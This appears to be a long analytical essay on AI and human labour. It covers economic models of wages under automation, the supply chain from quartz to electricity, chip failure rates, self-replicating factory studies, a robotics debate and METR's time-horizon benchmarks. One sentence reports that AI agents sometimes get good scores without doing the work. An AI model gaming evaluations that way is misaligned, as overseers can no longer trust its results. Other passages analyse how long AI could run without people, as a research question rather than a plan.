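| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Small and shrinking |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 | Total |

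Wages recover in the bout of automation because capital accumulates until the few tasks that only people can do are again the scarce part of production. The earlier collapse in wages therefore does not mean that the economy no longer needs human labour.

Wages in the model therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to how fast saving builds up capital. With the paper's parameter values, and assuming some tasks always remain unautomated, wages keep growing in the long run if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and grow fastest at 9%. Above 18%, capital can't accumulate quickly enough to keep labour scarce. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a plainer account of the same scenarios, concludes that wages may decline even if full automation never arrives.

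Two extensions of the model change the outlook for wages. If production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as minerals, that input limits how much capital is worth accumulating. When minerals receive 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though there are always some tasks that only humans can do. Automating research instead raises wages, because faster technical progress increases the return on every input, including labour. Korinek and Suh consider both effects plausible but leave it to others to model them together.

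### Work that growth can do without

In these models every task is essential, so a single task that machines can't do makes people indispensable. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops this assumption. He calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. Producing energy, growing food and maintaining infrastructure are likely examples. Work is supplementary if it can stay fixed, at a bounded price, while everything else expands. His candidates include crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics.

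He assumes that someone discovers how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute (computing capacity together with the energy and machinery it controls), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale, so doubling both compute and labour doubles output.

From these premises, Restrepo shows that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Suppose a machine needs five units of compute to do what an engineer does in a day. If she does the job, those five units are free for something else, so her day is worth as much as five units of compute. Her work multiplies the value of the machines around her until machines can do her job, after which it only adds to their output. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute.

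If five units of compute can do a worker's job, her wage can't exceed the price of those five units. Supplementary workers earn less than the cost of the compute that would replace them, because otherwise someone would automate their jobs. Wages stay above zero, but labour's share of income approaches zero as compute grows. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas in his AGI economy "we would not be missed".

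The second premise is as important as the first. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. If replacing a person took as much computation as their brain performs, those computers could replace between a thousand and a hundred thousand people. Even if someone discovered how to build AGI tomorrow, the economy would still need nearly everyone. If the world's computers reached 10^30 operations a second, eight billion human brains would add less than 1% to the total. The brain is only a rough guide to how much computation a machine needs, since machines do some tasks with far less and may need more for others.

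Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, argue that the premise that machines can do everything is stronger than necessary. Machines need only be able to do some set of tasks whose expansion allows output to grow indefinitely. An economy could then grow without human labour even if, for example, machines never replaced athletes.

Thompson and colleagues have more serious doubts about compute. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, and although the chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have compensated so far. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But cost can delay automation long after machines are capable of it. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of tasks that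 computer vision could already perform, which found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

What limits automation also affects how workers experience the change. If compute is scarce, firms automate the cheapest tasks first, workers shift gradually to others, and Restrepo finds that total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate some tasks, firms automate each one as soon as someone discovers how. People whose skills machines can't yet copy may earn a large premium until firms automate the last task that uses those skills. Their pay then drops abruptly to the cost of the compute that could replace them.

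### AI that needs a person for every job

Plentiful compute would not make people redundant if every piece of work still required a person. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, compares autonomous AI, which can attempt a problem without human involvement, with non-autonomous AI, which needs a person to exercise judgement, take responsibility or do something physical for every unit of output. He builds on a model by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs in which solving a problem is worth 1, people differ in the share of problems they can solve, and anyone who gets stuck can ask someone who knows more.

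If there are more worthwhile problems than compute can handle, everyone has work. People who know less than the AI use it as an assistant, and people who know more solve the problems it can't. Their time has value because it saves compute. If there is more compute than the problems require and the AI is autonomous, the price of compute falls to zero, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and most income goes to whoever owns the problems. If compute is just as abundant but the AI is not autonomous, human time becomes the bottleneck and all income goes to labour. Wages also become more equal, because expertise adds less when everyone has a capable, free assistant.

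Of the three cases, output depends completely on people only when AI is not autonomous. This amounts to an elasticity of substitution of zero between machines and people, since no number of machines can replace a missing person. When AI is autonomous but compute is scarce, everyone has a job, but the machines could still produce output without them. For example, if an AI solves 80% of the problems it attempts, 100 units of compute would still solve 80 of 100 problems without any people.

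Garicano adds that firms can create new problems for AI to work on. Someone has to turn a vague need into a clear task, supply the data and check the result. Suppose this costs 0.3 per problem, a solved problem is worth 1, and the AI succeeds 80% of the time. Each attempt then earns 0.5 on average, so firms keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again, and human time keeps its value. If the cost were 0.9, firms would create no tasks, and people who knew less than the AI would have nothing to do. He concludes that people will be displaced as horses were only if AI is autonomous, compute exceeds the available problems, and creating new problems costs too much.

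Garicano's example of non-autonomous AI is radiology. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and by the next year AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet in 2025 demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs. Garicano attributes this to the variety of real cases and to legal liability, which keep a doctor involved in every scan. Better AI models might handle the variety without removing the liability. The economic model also assumes one person for each problem. If a single doctor could approve a thousand scans an hour, hospitals would still need a doctor's approval for every scan, but they would employ very few doctors.

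### Comparative advantage

A common reply to fears of mass redundancy is David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which explains why a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade. Suppose a machine can produce 100 wiring plans or 10 repairs in an hour, while an electrician can produce one plan or two repairs. The machine is better at both, but two repairs would take it 12 minutes, enough time to draw 20 plans. If the electrician does the repairs instead, the economy gains 20 plans, and an employer could profitably pay her nearly the value of those plans for her hour's work.

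This keeps the electrician employed, but the economy could do without her. In an economy with 1,000 such machines and 100 electricians, each electrician saves 12 minutes of machine time an hour, so they add as much output as 20 machines, or about 2% of the total. With 100,000 machines, the same 100 electricians would add only 0.02%. Every electrician would still have work at the same pay, but output would barely fall if they all stopped working.

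Restrepo explains that if planning and repairs were both bottlenecks, machines would do both rather than leave all the repairs to people. Otherwise, the number of plans would grow with the number of machines, but the number of repairs would stay fixed, and growth would stop. With machines doing both, the price of a repair settles at the cost of the machine time it takes.

That price can fall a long way. If a new robot can do 1,000 repairs an hour instead of 10, two repairs take it about seven seconds and are worth a fifth of a plan. The electrician now earns more by drawing plans, at a rate of one an hour. She still has a comparative advantage and a job, but the value of an hour of her work has fallen from 20 plans to one.

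Restrepo proves that, if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, total wages can't fall below their level before AI and compute existed, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and carry on as before. The electrician's case is consistent with this, since without machines she would also have drawn one plan an hour. But Thompson and colleagues point out that today's workers are starting from partial automation, and it is unclear that completing it would benefit them. They note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The electrician has lost 95% of her pay measured in plans, even though she is no worse off than if machines had never existed.

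The proof also fails when other inputs are scarce, as Restrepo acknowledges. A zone without AI needs land and energy, and the AI economy would bid for both. If the electrician's food, heating and rent cost the equivalent of 16 plans a day, eight hours' work at one plan an hour would pay for only half of them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from labour and these other inputs would still rise, but this is little help to someone who owns only her labour.

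### Work that might outlast full capability

Some work might stay with people even if machines could do all of it better and more cheaply. The simplest case, which Bostrom concedes, is a product that customers value because a person made it. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute could replace athletes, because human struggle and achievement make sport worth watching. Restrepo believes that enough compute could make up for most shortfalls in the "human touch". He imagines an AI that matches the world's best therapists, knows its patient perfectly and is always available, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist.

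Both may be right about their own examples. A patient wants to recover, and may accept whatever treatment works best. A marathon spectator wants to see people run the distance, even though a vehicle could cover it faster. How far consumers keep preferring human workers will depend on how much of a product's value lies in the result and how much in the way it was produced. Even a strong preference may give way if the machine's product is good enough, as Bostrom allows. Tastes may also change, and some listeners might come to admire music because a machine composed it.

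Such preferences could provide many jobs, but how well they paid would depend on how people spent their growing incomes. If people spent a steady or rising share on human performers and craftspeople, labour's share of income could hold up, as it does in the model of Aghion and colleagues. If they wanted only a fixed amount of this work, it would be supplementary in Restrepo's sense, and the rest of the economy would outgrow it. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people spend more on healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer, but this doesn't show that they would insist on humans providing these services.

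A society may also reserve jobs for people on principle. Korinek and Suh call work such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers "nostalgic jobs", and find that enough of it could keep labour scarce and wages growing even when full automation was possible. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that reserved work for people to make wages grow as fast as possible would let automation run freely until year 14 and then hold it back. Wages would grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of its potential output.

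They also give two reasons why such jobs might not last. If machine judges proved much fairer than human ones, keeping human judges could become hard to defend. And a robot priest might become so convincing that nobody could tell it from a human.

The fairness argument works only against some moral objections to machine judges. People who want human judges because they make fewer errors or explain their decisions better have no reason to keep them once machines do both better. But people who think only a fellow human has the standing to condemn someone can still want human judges however capable machines become, though this view would be harder to hold if human judges were known to jail many more innocent people than machines did. Even if judges remained human, a shortage of them would close the courts without stopping factory production.

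*Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (Francois, 2019) makes the broadest claim about how much human work will remain. Francois assumes that machines do all production and invention better than people, and that safeguards can stop any that turn against human welfare. People would still have to decide what goals the machines should pursue. Suppose a society in 2035 tells them to maximise human welfare, and they spend the next 15 years redesigning themselves for that purpose. By 2050, people may care much more about animals. Somebody would then have to find out what the machines are doing, explain it to the public, work out what citizens now want and change the machines' goals. Francois argues that machines can help but cannot take over the whole process, because they are still pursuing the goals under review. He expects this work to occupy most of the human workforce,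 especially in societies that give everyone a say.

His argument is persuasive about whose values should count, but less so about how much labour this would take. A machine could investigate other machines, write the explanations and survey public opinion. Citizens would still have to consider the questions and answer them, which might take each of them a few evenings a year. If everyone stopped answering, production would continue, with the machines still making what people had wanted in 2035.

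## The physical supply chain behind AI and the people who run it

In economic models with bottleneck tasks, people remain indispensable as long as there is at least one essential task that machines can't do. AI itself depends on many such tasks today, along a supply chain that runs from mining to electricity supply. If the people at one stage left, existing AI systems might stop within hours or keep running for years, depending on the stage.

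### From quartz to electricity

Chips begin as quartz, which miners dig up and furnace workers heat with carbon to extract the silicon. Chemical plants remove almost all the impurities from the silicon. Wafer makers then melt it in a crucible, slowly draw it out as a single crystal and saw the crystal into thin discs. The crucible must also be made of quartz, so pure that very few mines can supply it. Most of the labour at this stage is physical, such as driving, loading and repairing heavy equipment. Geologists and process engineers do the cognitive work, deciding where to dig and how fast to pull the crystal.

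In a chip factory, or fab, lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto wafers, and other machines etch the patterns or add new material. Each wafer goes through hundreds of these steps over several months. Automatic carriers move the wafers between machines, so people rarely touch them, and the staff mostly keep the machines working. When a machine begins to produce faults, an engineer does the cognitive labour of working out why from the measurements, and a technician does the physical labour of replacing the worn part. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, also has its own engineers service them at customers' fabs.

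Packaging plants cut the finished wafers into chips, mount the chips beside their memory and test them. Other factories build the chips into servers, which technicians install and repair in data centres. The last column of the table below gives rough estimates of how long existing AI systems could run near full capacity if the workers at one stage left and everyone else stayed.

| Stage | Physical labour | Cognitive labour | Time before existing AI systems suffer |
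|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz and ores | Digging, hauling, repairing equipment | Surveying, planning the mine | Years |
| Wafers | Loading furnaces, handling crystals | Controlling purity and crystal growth | Years |
| Lithography and other chip-making | Servicing and repairing machines | Diagnosing faults, adjusting the process | A year or more |
| Packaging and servers | Repairing machines, assembling servers | Tracing defects | Months to years |
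| Data centres | Replacing parts, repairing pumps and fans | Monitoring, planning repairs | Days to months |
| Electricity | Delivering fuel, repairing lines and stations | Balancing supply and demand | Hours to weeks |

The delay is longest at the start of the chain because existing chips don't need any more quartz. Growth would stop much earlier. If the fab workers left, AI companies would keep their chips but would soon receive no new ones.

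The most urgent work tends to require the most common skills. Every country has people who can repair power lines, but only a few places have people who can run an advanced fab. An AI industry without people could fail within days if power lines went unrepaired, and even if it survived that, it could fail a decade later because it couldn't run its fabs.

### Failing chips and failing power

Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 language model gives some idea of how fast AI hardware would decay without replacements. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* reports that the run used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and that unexpected problems interrupted it 419 times in 54 days. Faulty chips caused 148 of the interruptions, and faults in their attached memory caused another 72. These 220 faults are equivalent to 1.3% of the number of chips in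 54 days, or about 9% a year.

If chips fail at a constant annual rate *f* and are not replaced, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−*ft*). With *f* = 0.09, about 64% would remain after five years and 41% after ten. An AI population that could run on any working chips would shrink slowly, and better software could make up for some of the loss.

The true rate could be lower, because a restart may clear the fault behind an interruption. It could also be higher, because old chips may fail faster than new ones, and all chips would fail faster if nobody maintained the cooling. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses a rate of one failure per chip every 50,000 hours, or about 17.5% a year, which would leave 42% of chips working after five years. That rate matches the Llama run if all 419 interruptions count as chip failures, but 54 of them were software bugs, according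 to the breakdown Lockwood gives.

The effect of a fault also depends on what the chips are doing. In the Llama run, they all worked on one job, so a fault in any of them could stop the rest, and this happened about every three hours. If the same chips ran thousands of separate copies of a smaller model, each fault would stop only one copy.

The electricity would fail much sooner than the chips. Generation has to match demand from second to second. Automatic controls do most of this, but they can't clear a fallen tree from a line. A coal-fired station stops when it has burned its stockpile, which may take weeks, and a gas-fired one stops when the pipeline pressure drops. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for well over a year, but its safety systems will shut it down if the grid becomes unstable. Many data centres have diesel generators, usually with fuel for a few days. A site with its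 own solar panels and batteries might last longest, until a pump or an inverter broke.

These times are uncertain because nobody has tested how long a national grid would run without people. But even if the grid lasted a month, at least 98% of the chips would still be working when the power went off, at either failure rate. For AI systems to outlast a sudden loss of all people, robots would have to take over the work of linemen and station crews before it mattered whether they could also make chips.

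### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

An AI industry would have to make all its own spare parts to keep running after its stock ran out. In engineering, a system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and information that it supplies itself. The idea comes from research on self-replicating machines, which the mathematician John von Neumann began in the 1940s.

One old objection to self-replicating machines is that a machine would need a complete description of itself to make a copy. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) lists this as one of several arguments people have made that machines can't reproduce.

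*Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes von Neumann's design for a machine that builds a copy of itself. The machine sits on an imaginary lake where unlimited copies of every necessary part float: switches, delays, sensors, girders, and devices that move, cut and join other parts. It carries a tape that describes the machine but not the tape. The machine first reads the tape as instructions, picks the parts out of the water and builds a second machine. It then copies the tape without interpreting it and attaches the copy to the new machine, so the tape never has to describe itself.

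The lake supplies finished switches and sensors, which makes the job far easier than it would be in practice, when an AI industry would have to make its own. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), von Neumann also put off the question of fuel and energy, and never completed the design. Burks notes that the model was meant for studying logic and control, since its parts are too complex for it to represent the chemistry or physics of reproduction. It proves that self-copying isn't contradictory, but doesn't show how hard the parts are to make. *More Recent Developments* reports that in a 1969 review, the computer scientist Michael Arbib called this remaining difficulty the "fixed point problem of components", meaning that a self-reproducing system has to be able to make all its own parts.

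### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team at a NASA study in California tried to design a system that could do this (report edited by Freitas and Gilbreath). The team proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, which would unpack itself and grow into a factory. Five robots would melt lunar soil into paving slabs, while others mined more soil and carried it to a chemical plant. Other machines would turn the plant's materials into parts and assemble them. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts.

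The team estimated the mass of each part of the seed. The solar roof came to 22 tons, the paving robots to 12, the mining robots to 4.4, the repair robots to 4 and the central computer to 2.2. The chemical plant was the most uncertain item, at 15 to 76 tons. After a year of unpacking, the factory would make 100 tons of its own components each working year, enough for a second factory. If each factory then built one copy a year, there would be 512 after ten working years, or 20 calendar years on the team's timetable.

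Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish three kinds of closure. Matter closure means the factory can make and assemble all its own parts. Energy closure means it can generate enough power in the right form. Information closure means it can control all the work without instructions from people or computers outside it. For each kind, the team also checked whether the factory could make every necessary item in sufficient quantity and fast enough. A factory that can make ball bearings still lacks closure if it makes 800 a year and needs 1,000.

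If the factory can't make bearings, its designers add a machine that can, but that machine has parts of its own, and some of them may require yet more machines. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, this process ends only if each part requires fewer than one new part on average. If a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each requires an average of half a new one, the list ends at 2,000. With an average of 0.9, it ends at 10,000, and with 1 or more, it never ends. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering paper, therefore describes standard parts as essential.

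The last few per cent of materials are also the most expensive. The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. For a given element, this ratio is

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 0.93. Lunar soil in the areas they considered contains about 14.4 parts per million of copper. If copper made up 1% of the factory, R would be 0.01/(0.93 × 0.0000144), or about 750 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of factory.

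The team's own design avoided rare elements and used only 18 elements in total, all of which it could get at a ratio of 45. A factory using the 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s would need a ratio of 2,984. Yet all the designs the team compared passed 90% closure at ratios between 2 and 14. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to settle for 90–95% and ship the rest from Earth.

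Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", after the vitamins that people must get from food because their bodies can't make them. Earlier studies of space manufacturing had found that 4–10% of the material would have to come from Earth. Likely imports were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. The NASA team treated importing as optional. Freitas and Merkle explain that the team aimed for a factory that would meet all its own needs for matter and energy, with a 7-ton plant to make chips on the Moon, but not necessarily all its needs for information. People on Earth could have supervised the factory or even operated it by remote control.

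A later plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017), would import as little as 12 tons of equipment from Earth to the Moon over about 20 years. People would operate the machines remotely at first, and each generation of machines would make more of its own parts, until the industry needed neither people nor imports. AI's supply chain on Earth might become independent of people in much the same way, with people still supplying the hardest parts long after machines were doing most of the production.

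### The missing one per cent

The copper example shows why measuring closure by mass can mislead. If the factory processed 14 kilograms of soil for every kilogram of new factory, it would get less than 2% of the copper it needed. But copper is only 1% of the factory's mass, so with all other materials in good supply, it would still have 99% closure even though it couldn't wire its motors.

Chips are a more serious case, because every machine in an automated factory needs them. A 100-ton factory that makes everything except one ton of chips also has 99% closure. If chip deliveries stop, it can still make frames, motors and cables, but none of its new robots will work. The old ones will fail as their chips do. At a failure rate of 9% a year, about 64% of the original machines would still work after five years. A store of 450 kilograms of spare chips would delay this decline by five years. But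 the factory would need a full ton of chips to double in size once, and 512 tons to double after growing to 512 times its original size. Even if the imported share stays at 1%, a growing factory therefore needs more from outside every year.

One space factory plan on the National Space Society's website calls for 143,000 tons of material from the Moon and about 4,900 tons from Earth. The material from Earth includes 21 tons of dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its useful electrical properties. Dopants make up only about 0.014% of the total mass, but without them the plan's 27,000 tons of silicon would be useless for electronics.

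Chips are the usual missing part because making them takes so much equipment. Freitas and Merkle quote a researcher named Friedman, who observed that many tons of machinery produce only a few ounces of microchips, which puts microelectronics at the top of everyone's list of vitamin parts. They estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. The problem has probably grown since 1980, when the NASA team allowed 7 tons for its whole chip plant. One of today's most advanced lithography machines weighs more than the team's entire 100-ton seed.

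Closure can also be complete while people remain indispensable. Freitas and Merkle cite the factories of the United States, which together make every kind of machine they contain, as proof that complete closure of matter and energy is possible. As they use the term, closure doesn't depend on whether people or computers control the machines. But production would stop if everyone left those factories, so the example proves that a set of machines can make all its own parts when people operate them. AI could supply much of the control that people now provide, but most of the physical labour would still require capable robots.

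### Robot hands and repair bills

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon such robots will exist. In their 2026 debate for the magazine Asterisk, they agreed that factories already produce humanoid robots but that these robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra put the number produced at thousands or tens of thousands. She thinks the main problem is the AI that controls them. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful fairly quickly, as better software did for self-driving cars.

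Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is comparatively easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it requires exactly the right force. A human hand can do this because it has many touch sensors and can move in many ways. The magazine's Clara Collier mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack sensors that can record the signals that guide a human hand, so developers can't collect the data needed to train them. She added that others expect different sensors to compensate, much as self-driving cars use radar and lasers because their cameras see less well than human eyes.

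Cotra wanted to know whether good robot hands don't exist because they are too expensive or because nobody knows how to build them. If someone could build one for $100 million, mass production might make them affordable. She would like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots factories make. As evidence of progress in the software that controls robots, she mentioned Google DeepMind's 2025 videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings, though that is still far from repairing a pump in a flooded basement.

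Lee gave equal weight to durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If production is steady, the number of robots in service equals yearly output times average working life in years. Factories that make 10,000 robots a year could keep 100,000 in service if each lasted ten years, but only about 190 if each lasted a week.

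Repairs extend a robot's life but take labour. If a robot works 100 hours between breakdowns and each repair takes 10 hours of robot labour, including the labour of making the new part, then a tenth of all robot labour goes on repairs. If each repair takes more than 100 hours, the robots can't keep themselves running even if they do nothing else, so they will need people no matter how many robots there are. This resembles the NASA team's rule for parts, because maintaining each machine must create less work than the machine can do.

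Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate from annual doublings in production once everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth is quite predictable once it starts. If output started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth, if none wore out. That fits his guess that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to robots on that scale. He doubted that anyone could use output trends to predict when repair costs would fall, and compared this with self-driving cars. Ten years earlier, Waymo's software had handled 99% of situations correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

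He also conceded that robots may not need perfect hands. If cheap, reliable robots were plentiful, people could redesign other machines to suit the robots, for example by fitting bigger knobs. I-shaped gaps and cramped spaces would remain a problem, but a new fab or power station could be built with wide access and standard fittings.

### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Even robots with excellent hands would need to know what to do in a fab. Lee's example of the vanished semiconductor workers suggests that much of this knowledge is tacit, learned from experience and never written down. Lee questioned whether training AI on such knowledge would be as profitable as Cotra expects.

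If a fab's machines already run as fast as they can, replacing the staff saves their salaries but doesn't produce more chips. Fabs have probably already automated most routine tasks. The remaining staff fix machines when something goes wrong, sometimes in the middle of the night, and few people outside Taiwan know how to do it.

Collier and Cotra answered that the large profits would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and attempts to build fabs in America have run short of trained workers. Lee accepted that more fabs would be profitable, but thought the main obstacle might be transferring the experts' knowledge. If so, companies would have an even stronger reason to capture that knowledge, so Cotra and Collier seem to have the better argument about incentives.

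However, strong incentives don't guarantee enough data. An AI can learn from many examples of a fault that occurs every week, but it may have no examples of one that occurs every five years. The trial and error that Cotra proposes for unfamiliar problems could be slow in a fab, because a wafer takes months to finish and some defects appear only in the final tests. An AI industry with reliable power and a large stock of chips could withstand that delay, but one whose chips were failing faster than it could replace them might not.

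### The last one per cent of each job

Lee observed that a cheap robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task if a person brings it the parts. A humanoid robot that could fetch the parts itself would cost more and break more often. He therefore expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs, keep people for the rest, and expand using that mix of robots and people. For this reason he watches humanoid robots in particular, and if they remain rare while other robots improve, he will take it as a sign that people still have an essential role. Cotra would count any kind of automation along the supply chain as progress.

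As with Lee's mine in Chile, somebody has to be nearby to do the last 1%, and this can take many more people than the hours of work alone would require. If AI's supply chain had 50,000 mines, substations, factories and other sites, and each needed one hour of human work a day at an unpredictable time, the work would total 350,000 hours a week, which about 9,000 people could do by working 40 hours each. But keeping one person on site day and night would take at least four people per site, or more than 200,000 altogether. If spare parts and storage allowed faults to wait until morning, one repairer could cover several sites, and fewer people would be needed.

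Lee thought that even a society in which AI made all the high-level decisions would need tens of millions of people, though he later said he didn't know whether the figure was millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guesses that AI depends on tens of millions of people today. Both numbers are guesses. A proper count would have to trace every supplier and decide how much of a miner's or truck driver's work to attribute to AI when most of it serves other industries.

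Early plans for "unmanned" factories show how the number of people needed can fall or rise with automation. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a Japanese study of a factory that would employ 10 people instead of about 750. They also report that the robot maker Fujitsu FANUC was opening a plant where robots would make other robots, with 100 supervisors and a first-year output worth $70 million. Within five years, the company expected 200 people to produce $300 million worth. The workforce would have doubled even though each person's output more than doubled. If AI production grows fast enough, the number of people it depends on could likewise rise for a while as robots take over more of each job.

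*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, energy supply, hardware manufacturing and advanced sensing. Yamakawa asked several language models to rate how hard each would be with direct human help, remote help or none. He concluded that complete independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology, and that human help could shorten this considerably. The list is useful, but the ratings are weak evidence because the models were drawing on common opinion and Yamakawa had no independent way to check their answers.

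### A different technology base

All these estimates assume that future AI will run on chips like today's and use robots of metal and plastic. Cotra suggests that AI could eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which would copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines would make most of the supply chain unnecessary, including quartz mines, lithography machines and power lines. Bacteria show that something very small can make all its own parts from its surroundings, but no bacterium does anything like the computation that AI requires.

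Freitas and Merkle estimate that a conventional chip-making machine needs about 24 days to make its own weight in chips, while a proposed mechanical arm of about four million atoms could assemble its own weight in about four seconds. Nobody has built the arm, and their estimate assumes that it would work as designed.

In the debate, Lee agreed that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some alternative, but thought it might take decades. He said that aeroplanes surpass birds in some respects, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Conventional manufacturing also has no equivalent to a human finger healing after a cut. Cotra thinks that AI far more intelligent than any person might discover such technology much faster. She described AI systems in a data centre directing people and robots through the necessary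 laboratory experiments, so the AI would still depend on existing chips, power stations and workers until the new machines could reproduce by themselves.

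## Experiments in which AI systems work without human help

Much of the labour behind AI is cognitive, and researchers can remove people from cognitive work far more cheaply than from a chip factory. Researchers give an AI agent a task, some tools and a budget, let it work alone, and judge what it produces. The results so far depend heavily on whether a computer can check the answer.

### Time horizons

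METR measures an agent's ability in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes with 50% success. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The agent itself is usually several times faster, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can work unattended.

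The calculation starts with people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, and falls back on estimates where it has no reliable timings. A model then makes six independent attempts at every task, and software scores them. Staff review suspicious runs, because an agent sometimes gets a good score without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

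p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take humans 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 27 minutes. These figures imply that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. If each doubling cut the odds by about 56% instead, and the 50% figure stayed the same, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of nearly an hour and a half.

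| Time a person takes | Opus 4.5's chance of success on this curve |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer because the time a task takes people only loosely predicts how hard it is for a model. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Letting it try again would help only with the mixed group.

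*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

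An employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised may need it to succeed much more than 80% of the time. Extrapolating the same curve would put Opus 4.5's 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Horizons have since grown quickly. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those would take people. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

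METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), draws on a wider set of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the added tasks are ones that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

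Even a reliable horizon of eight hours would not mean that an agent could do a day of somebody's job. METR times people who are new to each task, whereas an employee who knows the project may need far less time. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and METR found that their performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI and Google is a matter of minutes.

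### Research questions with no answer key

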